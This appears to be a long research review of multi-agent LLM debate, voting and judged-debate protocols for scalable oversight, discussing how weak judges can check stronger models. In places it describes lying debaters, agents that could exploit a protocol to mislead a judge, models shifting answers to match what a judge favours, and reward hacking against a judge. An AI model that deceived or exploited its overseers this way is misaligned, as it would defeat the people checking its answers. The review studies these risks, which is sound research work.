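Discussion beat the vote on all five benchmarks, and scored twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam. The budgets were not equal, since the team had four rounds of discussion, and with 100 questions a gap of two or three points means little. A likely reason for the larger gaps is that a vote counts the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's, while in a discussion the weak models sometimes adopt the strong one's answer. But the best single model did at least slightly better than the team on every benchmark, so someone who already knew which model was best would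 have done better to use it alone.

The paper's headline figure, that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, uses a harsher standard. It compares the team with an imaginary picker who chooses a correct agent whenever there is one, and no real model reaches that level. When the researchers told the teams which agent had the most expertise on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but nobody would have that information in practice.

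Nguyen and colleagues improved debate by changing what the agents read. After each round, a filter agent passes on, word for word, only the messages that differ most from one another and from the majority's answer. Agents also see the last majority answer and a score for how uncertain the agent that wrote each message was. On average over six tests, this method was more accurate than a vote for all four small models they tried.

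| | Vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

If the vote counted only the agents' first answers, as it did for Choi and colleagues, it also used much less computation, so a larger vote might match the accuracy of debate with the filter. But with every model, debate was more accurate with the filter than without it, which suggests that ordinary debate does worse partly because it repeats the majority's view to every agent.

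In all these successes, the agents have some way to move towards the truth and not just towards each other. In the puzzles, an agent can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements. In the mixed teams, agents can follow a stronger member, and the filter keeps repeated messages from overwhelming a correct minority. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication can help: the agents hold different evidence, something outside the debate can check their claims, or they are different models whose errors are less alike.

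Agents that are given different evidence may not use it. In a task that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built to test this, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between four candidates. All five agents saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate. Six further facts favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. The agents chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time after debating, compared with 7.7 per cent for a vote and 25 per cent for random guessing. When the researcher replaced the agents' messages with ones from unrelated questions, the score rose to 24.8 per cent. A single agent that saw all the facts scored 92.5 per cent. All five agents mentioned both of the further facts they had seen in only 6 per cent of cases. Agents running a stronger model might share more, but the result supports giving all the agents the same documents, as the Maine and San Jose groups tried to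 do with their commissioned studies.

### Questions without an answer key

The minimum-wage question has no known correct answer to score against, so nobody can repeat these experiments on it directly. The problem of shared errors surely still applies. If nine copies of a model all answer that a wage rise has little effect, the ministry has measured how consistently one model gives its default answer, which is not the same as consulting nine economists. Agents that debate without assigned positions start from that same answer, and if they all settle on a mistake, no score will reveal it.

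Agents can check many of the facts in an account, such as the earlier job figures in the minimum-wage example, even if they can't check its conclusion. An objection to one of these facts can work as it did in the logic puzzles, because the other agent can open the study and see that the objection is right. This is harder when the agents disagree about how far to trust a whole type of study. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that, according to psychologists, human groups can match their best member when that member can be identified and can demonstrate that an answer is correct. Neither condition holds when two competent economists disagree about method. Wu and colleagues also warn that debates may need different measures of success where the evidence is ambiguous or the question subjective. On questions of value, a vote among copies of a model shows what the model tends to write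 and has no bearing on what a council ought to do.

The little evidence about writing is not encouraging for debate. Ferreira and colleagues had agents write biographies of 40 computer scientists, then checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims the article could confirm or contradict, 54.6 per cent were correct when one agent wrote alone, 55.6 per cent after a debate, and 64.6 per cent in a pool of nine independently written biographies. But a pool of nine texts is not a finished article, so a joint account may be more fairly compared with one agent's work, and debate made almost no difference there. Choi and colleagues had agents summarise news stories and found that further rounds of debate barely changed how closely the summaries matched reference versions. They measured the match by counting shared words, which would not detect a change in balance or accuracy.

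None of the comparisons above used the strongest models of late 2026. Those models might be better at recognising a good argument, which would help debate. But they are also more accurate before debating, so they have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that debate could lead them to abandon.

These tests may undervalue debate in one respect. A vote discards the losing answers along with the reasons for them, and a joint account needs those reasons. Tree-of-Debate's summaries, for instance, improved much more in explanation than in accuracy. A ministry could use both methods, first collecting ten independent answers, which takes little computation and shows how consistent the model's answers are, and then running one exchange between opposed agents to find the objections that belong in the text.

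## Should agents argue before a judge or resolve the dispute themselves?

After two agents have exchanged objections, the designer can have a judge assess the exchange or let the agents revise their views until they agree. Researchers have tested both arrangements, mainly to help people check AI systems that know more than they do. Readers who want to check a joint account also often know less than the agents that wrote it.

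### Why a lie should be easier to refute than to keep up

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using judged debate to train AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two agents answer a question, and may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person picks one winner, the agent that gave more true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

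"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge is ready to choose because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports but can follow each step. The debate stays short because the agents pursue a single line of objections instead of listing everything that could matter about either place.

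A mathematical example shows why this might work. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they reach a single number, which the judge can test. A competent opponent will always catch a false total this way, but if Alice's counts are all correct, the final test will confirm her count whichever halves Bob picks.

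Irving and colleagues also tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but on only 74.4 per cent if the liar could change its answer along the way. This is a good reason to make agents write down their claims before the argument begins, as the minimum-wage agents did.

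In a dispute about prime numbers, one exposed error settles the question. But an account of whether fluoride harms children rests on dozens of imperfect studies, and a flaw in one does not refute the conclusion. Irving and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also worry that people will reject sound arguments that conflict with their existing beliefs.

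### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps such people. The study used 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, and 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim, that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, is easy for someone who believes in masks to get wrong.

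Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. In the debate condition, two GPT-4o agents with access to sources then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the other condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one assigned side. The judge then answered again. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Share of correct judgements | Debate, before and after | One adviser, before and after | Debate's final lead |
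|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Among the sceptics, debate's lead over a single adviser was not statistically significant. They gained about seven points from debate, as much as the mainstream judges did, but they also improved with a single adviser. Each person judged several claims, so the 448 sessions provide less evidence than 448 different people would.

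Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Someone who always claimed to be 50 per cent sure would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did with one adviser and slightly worse than they did after a debate. The judges were still overconfident after a debate.

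The comparison is hard on the lone adviser, because Rahman and colleagues made it argue the false side about half the time. Their figures allow a separate calculation for each case:

| The adviser argued for | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| The false answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

The judges mostly followed whatever the adviser told them. If r is the share of claims on which the adviser argues the true side, the judges' accuracy should be about

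83.9r + 37.4(1 − r)

This equals debate's 70.1 per cent when r is 0.70. An adviser free to choose its side would therefore have helped these judges more than the debate did if it chose correctly more than about 70 per cent of the time. A good model given the relevant papers might well choose correctly that often.

The calculation assumes that an adviser is equally persuasive whether or not it chose its side, which may be wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade judges better when they defend what they already believe. An adviser that believes a wrong answer could therefore mislead judges more than one told to defend it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let an AI adviser choose its own answer, and weaker AI judges were equally convinced whether its choice was right or wrong. When the adviser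 faced an opponent, the judges followed its wrong choices much less often and its right choices slightly less often.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who questioned one adviser. This is a useful repeat with a stronger model and one debate per person. But the debate group started well below the other group, which gave it more room to improve, and the adviser again argued the false side half the time.

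### What would a balanced summary have done?

The COVID-19 study had no condition in which people read a single text that gave both sides, so we can't tell how much the judges gained from watching agents answer each other and how much from learning that there was another side.

The nearest test is older. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be misleading. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also read Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5's verdict with an explanation, or two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against. (A fifth group read both the passages and the verdict.)

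| What people read | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Showing people explanations for both sides made them less likely to accept GPT-3.5's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Because GPT-3.5 was right about 78 per cent of the time, this lost more correct answers than it saved. The two explanations also worked no better than the passages they were based on. Some of GPT-3.5's arguments for false positions were poor. One, against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, cited proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one had been there. Others were convincing enough to mislead people.

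*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with 192 people, who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Half of them read a model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right on 75 per cent of the questions. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong.

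A balanced summary would therefore probably have protected the COVID-19 judges from the worst effects of a false adviser, and might have worked almost as well as the debate. But both experiments used models from 2023 and gave people two one-sided arguments. A good account would also weigh the arguments and state which one the evidence favours. On claims with a clear answer, that could help readers much more than two one-sided arguments do, or mislead them more if the author weighed the evidence wrongly.

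### Letting the agents change their minds

In the usual experiment on judged debate, an agent has to defend its position even after it has lost the argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models are asked for the correct intermediate result in a puzzle about making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6 and never found a way to get from there to 24. By the fourth round it conceded that its opponent's solution was valid, but it kept arguing for 6 because the rules did not let it switch.

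Jiang and colleagues propose a protocol called disagreement resolution, which borrows from human mediation. It works like this:

1. Two agents answer a question independently and explain their reasoning. The protocol begins if their answers differ.
2. Each agent reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every specific conflict between them and says who has the stronger argument on each. This is how the agents look for the crux, which may be a premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question.
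3. Each agent updates its confidence in the two answers.
4. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other agent's, and writes out its reasoning again.
5. If the answers now match, the discussion stops. If not, the agents repeat steps 2 to 4, up to five times in all.
6. A judge reads the result and gives a final answer. The judge may reject an answer on which the agents agree.

Jiang and colleagues used only questions on which exactly one of the two agents was right at first. The discussion can then end in three ways:

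- **Truth consensus:** both agents hold the right answer.
- **Agreement trap:** both hold the wrong answer.
- **Disagreement collapse:** they still disagree when the turns run out. (Yao and colleagues' broader use of the phrase also covers the agreement trap.)

The judge's accuracy depends on how often each ending occurs:

Accuracy ≈ (1 − e₁) × P(truth consensus) + (1 − e₂) × q × P(disagreement collapse)

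Here e₁ is the chance that the judge rejects an agreed answer, e₂ is the chance that the judge chooses neither agent's answer when they still disagree, and q is the chance that the judge picks the right one of the two. The agreement trap adds almost nothing to accuracy, because a judge who accepts a wrong agreed answer is also wrong. In a debate with fixed positions, the agents always disagree at the end, so accuracy is roughly q. A judge who cannot follow the argument has to guess, which makes q about 0.5.

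### Results on 620 disagreements

Jiang and colleagues took 620 disagreements from three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions. Of these, 367 came from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other 253 from GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In one comparison, the judge read arguments from two advisers that never saw each other's work.

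| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points overall, but that margin is less impressive because judges did no better with debate than by guessing. One of the two answers was always right, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The judges did better than they had with debate when the advisers made their cases separately.

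The bottom row is less favourable to both protocols. Taking the stronger model's first answer, without any discussion, would have scored 64.6 per cent, though this requires knowing which model is stronger. Only GLM and Kimi scored higher through discussion.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a fairer test, dropping questions until each agent's initial answers were right about half the time. Always trusting the same agent would then score about 50 per cent. Disagreement resolution averaged 58.8 per cent across the 12 combinations of agents, judge and question set, while debate averaged 42.4 per cent. The discussion therefore does more than hand the decision to the stronger agent. But on the hardest questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude scored only about 35 per cent after resolving their disagreements, well below the 50 per cent expected from choosing an agent at random.

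### How often the agents agreed on the wrong answer

The published figures make it possible to estimate the size of the agreement trap. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, GPT-4o and Claude's discussions led to these results:

| Question set | Questions | Judge's accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 126 | 67.5% | 85 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 153 | 64.7% | 99 | 54 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 38.6% | 34 | 54 |
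| Total | 367 | 59.4% | 218 | 149 |

The agents reached agreement on 365 of the 367 questions, and the judge accepted 363 of those agreements. Nearly all of the 149 wrong answers must therefore have come from wrong agreements, so about four in ten agreements were wrong. For GLM and Kimi, the same calculation gives about three in ten. In each wrong agreement, one agent had started with the right answer and given it up.

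GPT-4o seems to have changed its mind too easily. It adopted the other agent's answer in 86 per cent of its recorded changes of answer, and more than a third of all its changes were from the right answer to a wrong one. Telling an agent to seek agreement or to resist it made almost no difference to GPQA accuracy, which stayed between 66.7 and 68.3 per cent.

The judge was meant as a safeguard but hardly ever rejected an agreement. A human judge might be more suspicious, although two experts who argue and then agree are very persuasive. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the agents are honestly trying to find the answer. An agent that tried to mislead could easily exploit a protocol that doesn't reward anyone for objecting.

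### Which arrangement suits which judge

When the agents nearly always agree, the judge's accuracy is close to the share of their agreements that are right. Debate is then better only if the judge can pick the right debater more often than that. With GPT-4o and Claude, this threshold was about 59 per cent over all the questions and higher on the easier sets.

On SuperGPQA, for example, the weaker judge, Gemma, was right 52.0 per cent of the time after a debate, which is close to guessing. GPT-4o-mini was right 68.3 per cent of the time. After the agents had resolved their disagreement, both judges were right 64.7 per cent of the time.

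Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by how well they answered each question set unaided. Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. They tested this only with GPT-4o and Claude as the agents, and the strongest judge was a model from 2023, so the exact point at which debate becomes better will surely differ for current models.

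Carro and colleagues found that general ability does not ensure that an AI judge benefits from debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, so a small model can become much less accurate when a skilled advocate argues for the wrong answer. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus after the debate.

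*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a plausible explanation of when debate works. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic can agree or disagree. Debate improved the judge's marking for three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation fits the other experiments fairly well.

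They also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and no agent had to defend a position it thought was false. This looks like the best arrangement for a judge who can open the sources and check an objection, and it takes little compute. A judge who can't do that is probably better off letting the agents resolve the dispute, but should realise that the answer then comes entirely from them. The judge should at least see both first answers and the argument that made one agent switch, because the final agreement looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

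Irving and colleagues intended debate for training, which these experiments mostly leave out. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that AI judges answered reading questions more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win debates. Training a lone adviser to persuade had no such benefit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate helps mainly over the course of training, by keeping a model from learning to exploit its judge's mistakes. Debaters trained this way might help judges more than the untrained ones that Rahman and Jiang used.

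### Choosing an answer and writing an account

Rahman's judges chose between true and false, and Jiang's chose one option from a list. Nobody in either study wrote or read an account of the dispute, so the results don't directly show whether such an account would be fair, complete or properly sourced. Both studies also needed questions with known answers. Experts had given a verdict on each of the 121 COVID-19 claims, even though the subject is contested. There is no such verdict on whether a council may fluoridate water against some residents' wishes, so researchers could not distinguish truth consensus from an agreement trap on a question like that.

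The scoring would also penalize some good accounts. Jiang and colleagues treat a discussion that ends in disagreement as a failure, which makes sense for a physics question but not when the evidence is inconclusive.

Irving and colleagues consider how debate could produce long answers, such as a 100-page summary of how well quantitative easing works. Each agent would choose a complete document at the start, then reveal short passages from either document during the debate. An agent could use these passages to expose a false sentence or show that its opponent's document left out an important study. But the paper only sketches the idea, and a judge who saw only a few disputed passages would have trouble telling whether the whole document gave each piece of evidence appropriate weight.

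The minimum-wage example shows a problem with using either protocol unchanged. The agent that argued for job losses had good reason to give up its 2 per cent figure, but in a debate with fixed positions it would have had to keep defending it. In disagreement resolution, it might have adopted its opponent's answer, and the discussion would have ended before anyone asked about pay across the border. To write the account, the agent needed to concede the figure but keep the objection. Both protocols treat a position as a single answer that an agent either keeps or abandons, so a system for writing accounts would have to let agents concede one claim at a time.

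## Do agents given different instructions really disagree?

In the minimum-wage example, one agent's instructions require it to argue that wage rises destroy jobs. A person playing devil's advocate does much the same, and psychologists have compared devil's advocates with dissenters who believe what they argue.

### Sincere and role-played dissent

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people came up with more and better solutions to a problem after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing a devil's advocate. Nemeth describes this experiment and an earlier one in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

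In the earlier experiment, groups of four discussed how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. Partitions separated the participants and they communicated only by computer, so the experimenters could replace the messages with prewritten ones. Everyone favoured a low award. In some groups, one member then appeared to argue for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases.

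Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original view.

The 2001 experiment used a management problem and three kinds of devil's advocate. Listeners either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it was the opposite of the script, or knew that it matched the script. None of the three made a significant difference to the number or quality of the solutions, while sincere dissent improved both. The third result is the most surprising, because that advocate differed from a sincere dissenter only in having been asked by the experimenter to argue. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone who is playing a role, since they have no hope of changing that person's mind.

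Later work partly supports this. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that kept putting money into a losing option. Groups did this less when their members really disagreed and they also had a devil's advocate. So role-play may be worth adding to real disagreement, even if it is a poor substitute for it.

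### Does a model have an opinion behind the role?

Because Nemeth's scripts were the same in every condition, her experiments measure how listeners react to knowing that someone is playing a role. They can't show whether sincere dissenters also find better arguments. For a joint account, the result is most worrying when the reader is human, because another agent usually doesn't know that its opponent was assigned a position. Readers of the minimum-wage account are told that its dissent came from an agent with an assigned position, and they may dismiss the dissent for that reason.

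A human devil's advocate also has a real opinion to return to afterwards, but it is less clear that a language model does. In autumn 2025, *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) challenged leading models on claims they had rejected in the strongest terms. Every model eventually accepted the claim or suspended judgement. Some newer models resisted personal appeals that had worked on older ones, but gave way after further arguments.

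*Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for opinions inside small open models. Agents running on these models answered questions that required an intermediate fact, and scripted peers then insisted on a different answer. When an agent switched to the peers' answer, the researchers could often still detect the original intermediate fact in the model's internal activity. They note that this does not prove belief, since the model may have worked the fact out again from the question.

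The result was different when a coordinator ordered the agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed. Before any pressure, the measure of the original fact was between 0.48 and 0.79 in the four models. Under orders, it was 0.25 in one model and at most 0.04 in the other three. These agents only had to state an answer, and a model that has to argue a case may well think about the other side. Still, an agent with an assigned position may not retain its own view, which is one more reason to save its default answer before assigning the position.

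### Arguing against the default answer

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* describes an experiment that first measured the models' default answers. The researchers collected 300 questions without a correct answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times and then answered reworded versions. The researchers dropped every question on which any model's answer depended on the wording, which left 145. At least one model therefore had no stable default answer to argue against on more than half of the questions.

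When the models could choose a side, they often abandoned their default answer if they had information that the judge was likely to disagree with it, but they rarely did so without any information about the judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their default answer, but GPT-5 rated a model's individual arguments against that answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported than its arguments for it. The opinions of the debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may partly explain this apparent contradiction. Haiku tended to favour the same side of a question whoever was arguing, with 84.5 per cent consistency in debates where both sides wrote at once. If the debaters and Haiku share a view, for example that a judge should refuse a bribe, a debater who defends its default answer is also arguing for the answer Haiku already favours.

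For a joint account, the quality ratings matter more than the wins. They suggest that an agent can write good objections to a view it would otherwise express. But GPT-5 didn't check the evidence when it rated how well an argument used it, and the debaters had no documents to draw on.

Newer models do not always stay in role. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested a system in which a critical, a balanced and a charitable advocate each assess a political statement. As the charitable advocate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to look for the statement's legitimate core, but it kept to this role in only 15 of 150 texts. By Dietrich's figures, about half of the other 135 were critical of the statement and the rest were neutral.

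This looks worse than it is, because the instructions also said that a fact-check took priority over the role. Dietrich then told Claude to look for a valid point even in statements that the fact-check contradicted. Claude now stayed charitable whenever it judged a statement to be at least largely plausible, about half the time when it judged it to be opinion or unverifiable, and never when it judged the facts to be selectively distorted. The opposite happened to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the critical advocate. In two of five attempts, it defended the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, which mainstream economic research supports.

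Mistral Large played the charitable role in 67 per cent of its texts, compared with 39 per cent for Claude. But Mistral Large also classified the texts, including its own.

An agent that refuses to defend a distorted claim helps readers, since a determined defence could create false balance. But a designer who has assigned three perspectives may wrongly believe that the account reflects all three. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) gives a more extreme example from agents that drafted a constitution. The same hostile character voted against none of the provisions when it ran on Mistral's model and against 94 per cent when it ran on Z.ai's. Designers therefore need to read what the agents wrote rather than rely on the roles they were assigned. In their debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, Carro and colleagues required each debater to follow one general line of argument, because they worried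 that models trained to be truthful would otherwise express the same position in different words.

### What changes when agents argue

Even if the agents stay in role and object to each other, the objections may not change what either agent concludes. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested this with committees of two or three recent models and 50 opinion questions from international surveys. The agents had no assigned positions. Each gave an answer and a paragraph of reasons, and then they replied to one another. The prompt for each reply was friendly (seek common ground), hostile (stress-test positions and do not agree without a substantive reason), or neutral (no instruction about tone).

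Qian measured five things separately:

1. **Stated agreement.** With each reply, the agent reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering, on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".
2. **The text of the reply.** Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the agreement expressed in the reply without seeing the agent's own label or the instruction about tone.
3. **Change after a reply.** The agent answered the survey question again each time it replied, so Qian could see whether its choice or its main conclusion had changed.
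4. **Strength.** For two open models, Qian could read the probability of each answer. These models also rated their own earlier paragraph on a seven-point scale.
5. **Change over the whole debate.** Qian compared each agent's first answer with its last.

The agents saw one another's first answers and replies, but none of the labels or later answers.

One exchange shows why the first and third measures can differ. GPT-5.6 Terra and a model called Inkling both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Under a hostile instruction, Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Terra still labelled its reply "strongly agree" because it shared Inkling's conclusion. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its reasons, but kept its answer.

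The table gives the results for committees of two.

| | Copies of one model | Models from one company | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement, friendly instruction | 92.3% | 81.0% | 70.7% |
| Strong agreement, hostile instruction | 16.7% | 19.3% | 9.7% |
| Leaning towards disagreement, hostile instruction | 12.0% | 23.0% | 43.7% |
| Changed answer after a reply | 4.1% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

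Across committees of both sizes, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of friendly replies and 9.5 to 19.3 per cent of hostile ones. Ratings of the text mostly matched these reports, so the hostile replies were in fact more critical. But the last answer was the same as the first in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons. Mixing agents from different companies led to more open disagreement but not to more changes of answer.

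The agents may still have paid attention to each other. With no instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with most of what they read, so they had little reason to change their answers. In the few cases where an agent met resistance and then strongly agreed with it, the agent usually changed its answer, doing so every time among models from the same company and 55 per cent of the time in mixed pairs.

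In an extra experiment that comes closer to assigning a position, Qian secretly told one agent in a mixed pair to argue against the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The share of recipients whose replies leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7 to 76.0 per cent, but only 7.7 per cent changed their answer, compared with 6.4 per cent in an ordinary debate. Unlike Nemeth's participants, the recipients could not have known that the opposition was role-play, so they cannot have discounted it for that reason.

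The secret opponent did affect how one model rated its own reasons. Qwen3.8-27B rated its earlier paragraph 6.76 out of 7 when it read neutral filler, 6.26 when it read an argument from an ordinary debate, and 5.54 when it read the secret opponent's argument. Inkling's ratings hardly changed. An effect like Qwen's could be useful in a writing system, because an account includes reasons as well as conclusions. Nemeth found that sincere dissent produced new ideas, but Qian did not count them.

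Qwen assigned a probability of 45.9 per cent to its chosen answer when it saw only the question, and 93.0 per cent when it also saw its own answer and reasons. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7 to 98.7 per cent. Qian attributes the jump to having stated an answer at all. An agent's confidence partway through a debate may therefore mostly reflect what it has already written, and an account should not report it as the strength of the evidence.

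Qian recommends giving agents different information or tools, because agents with the same context don't often tell each other anything new. That is plausible, but the agents also have to share what they know, and the small models in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-facts task rarely did.

### The AI Council

Designers can also give each viewpoint to a different model. Sela tried this in *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) with a system called the AI Council. In each deliberation, three agents argued for three policy options. Seven evaluators then read the debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's work. Each evaluator had to judge by one set of values, such as security, practicality or simplicity.

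Sela ran 120 deliberations, half on child welfare and half on housing. In 50 of them, every agent used the same small model, Mistral 7B. In the other 70, each evaluator had a different small model, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sela measured how far first choices were concentrated on one option. If v is the number of evaluators who chose the most popular option, the published values follow from:

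Concentration = (v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

An even split would score 0, though seven votes cannot divide evenly among three options, and a unanimous vote scores 100 per cent.

| | One model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% (5.6 votes) | 46.1% (4.5 votes) |
| Housing | 46.0% (4.5 votes) | 22.9% (3.4 votes) |

The figures in brackets convert Sela's averages back into votes for the most popular option. In both cases, about one evaluator in seven moved away from the favourite. On child welfare, this hardly affected the outcome. Intensive support for families won all 25 deliberations with one model and 32 of 35 with several. On housing, public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations with one model. With several models, however, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing won 12, deregulation won 3, and 5 were tied.

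Sela then asked Claude Sonnet 4 to score, from 0 to 1, how faithfully each evaluator had reasoned from its assigned values. Normally, an evaluator's first choice received two points and its second choice one, but Sela multiplied these points by the evaluator's score. On housing, the performance-focused evaluator averaged 0.95 and the simplicity-focused one averaged 0.61, so their first choices were worth about 1.9 and 1.2 points.

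This weighting had opposite effects on the two questions. On child welfare, some of the weakest reasoners agreed with the majority, so reducing their influence lowered concentration from 46.1 to 40.8 per cent. On housing, the two best reasoners usually both favoured deregulation, so giving them more influence raised concentration from 22.9 to 26.6 per cent. That increase is small, but the weighting also changed the winning option in 19 of the 35 housing deliberations. Sela's advice to publish both the weighted and unweighted results is sensible, since weighting could reduce a viewpoint's influence just because the designer gave it to a weaker model.

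Before settling on this method, Sela had tried three ways of getting the evaluators to reconsider their choices:

- **Showing them all the other evaluators' criticisms.** They fled to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had originally supported.
- **Showing them only criticism from an evaluator with conflicting values.** Even one relevant counter-argument was enough to make them give in.
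- **Asking them to check their own reasoning against their values.** In ten trials, no evaluator changed its vote.

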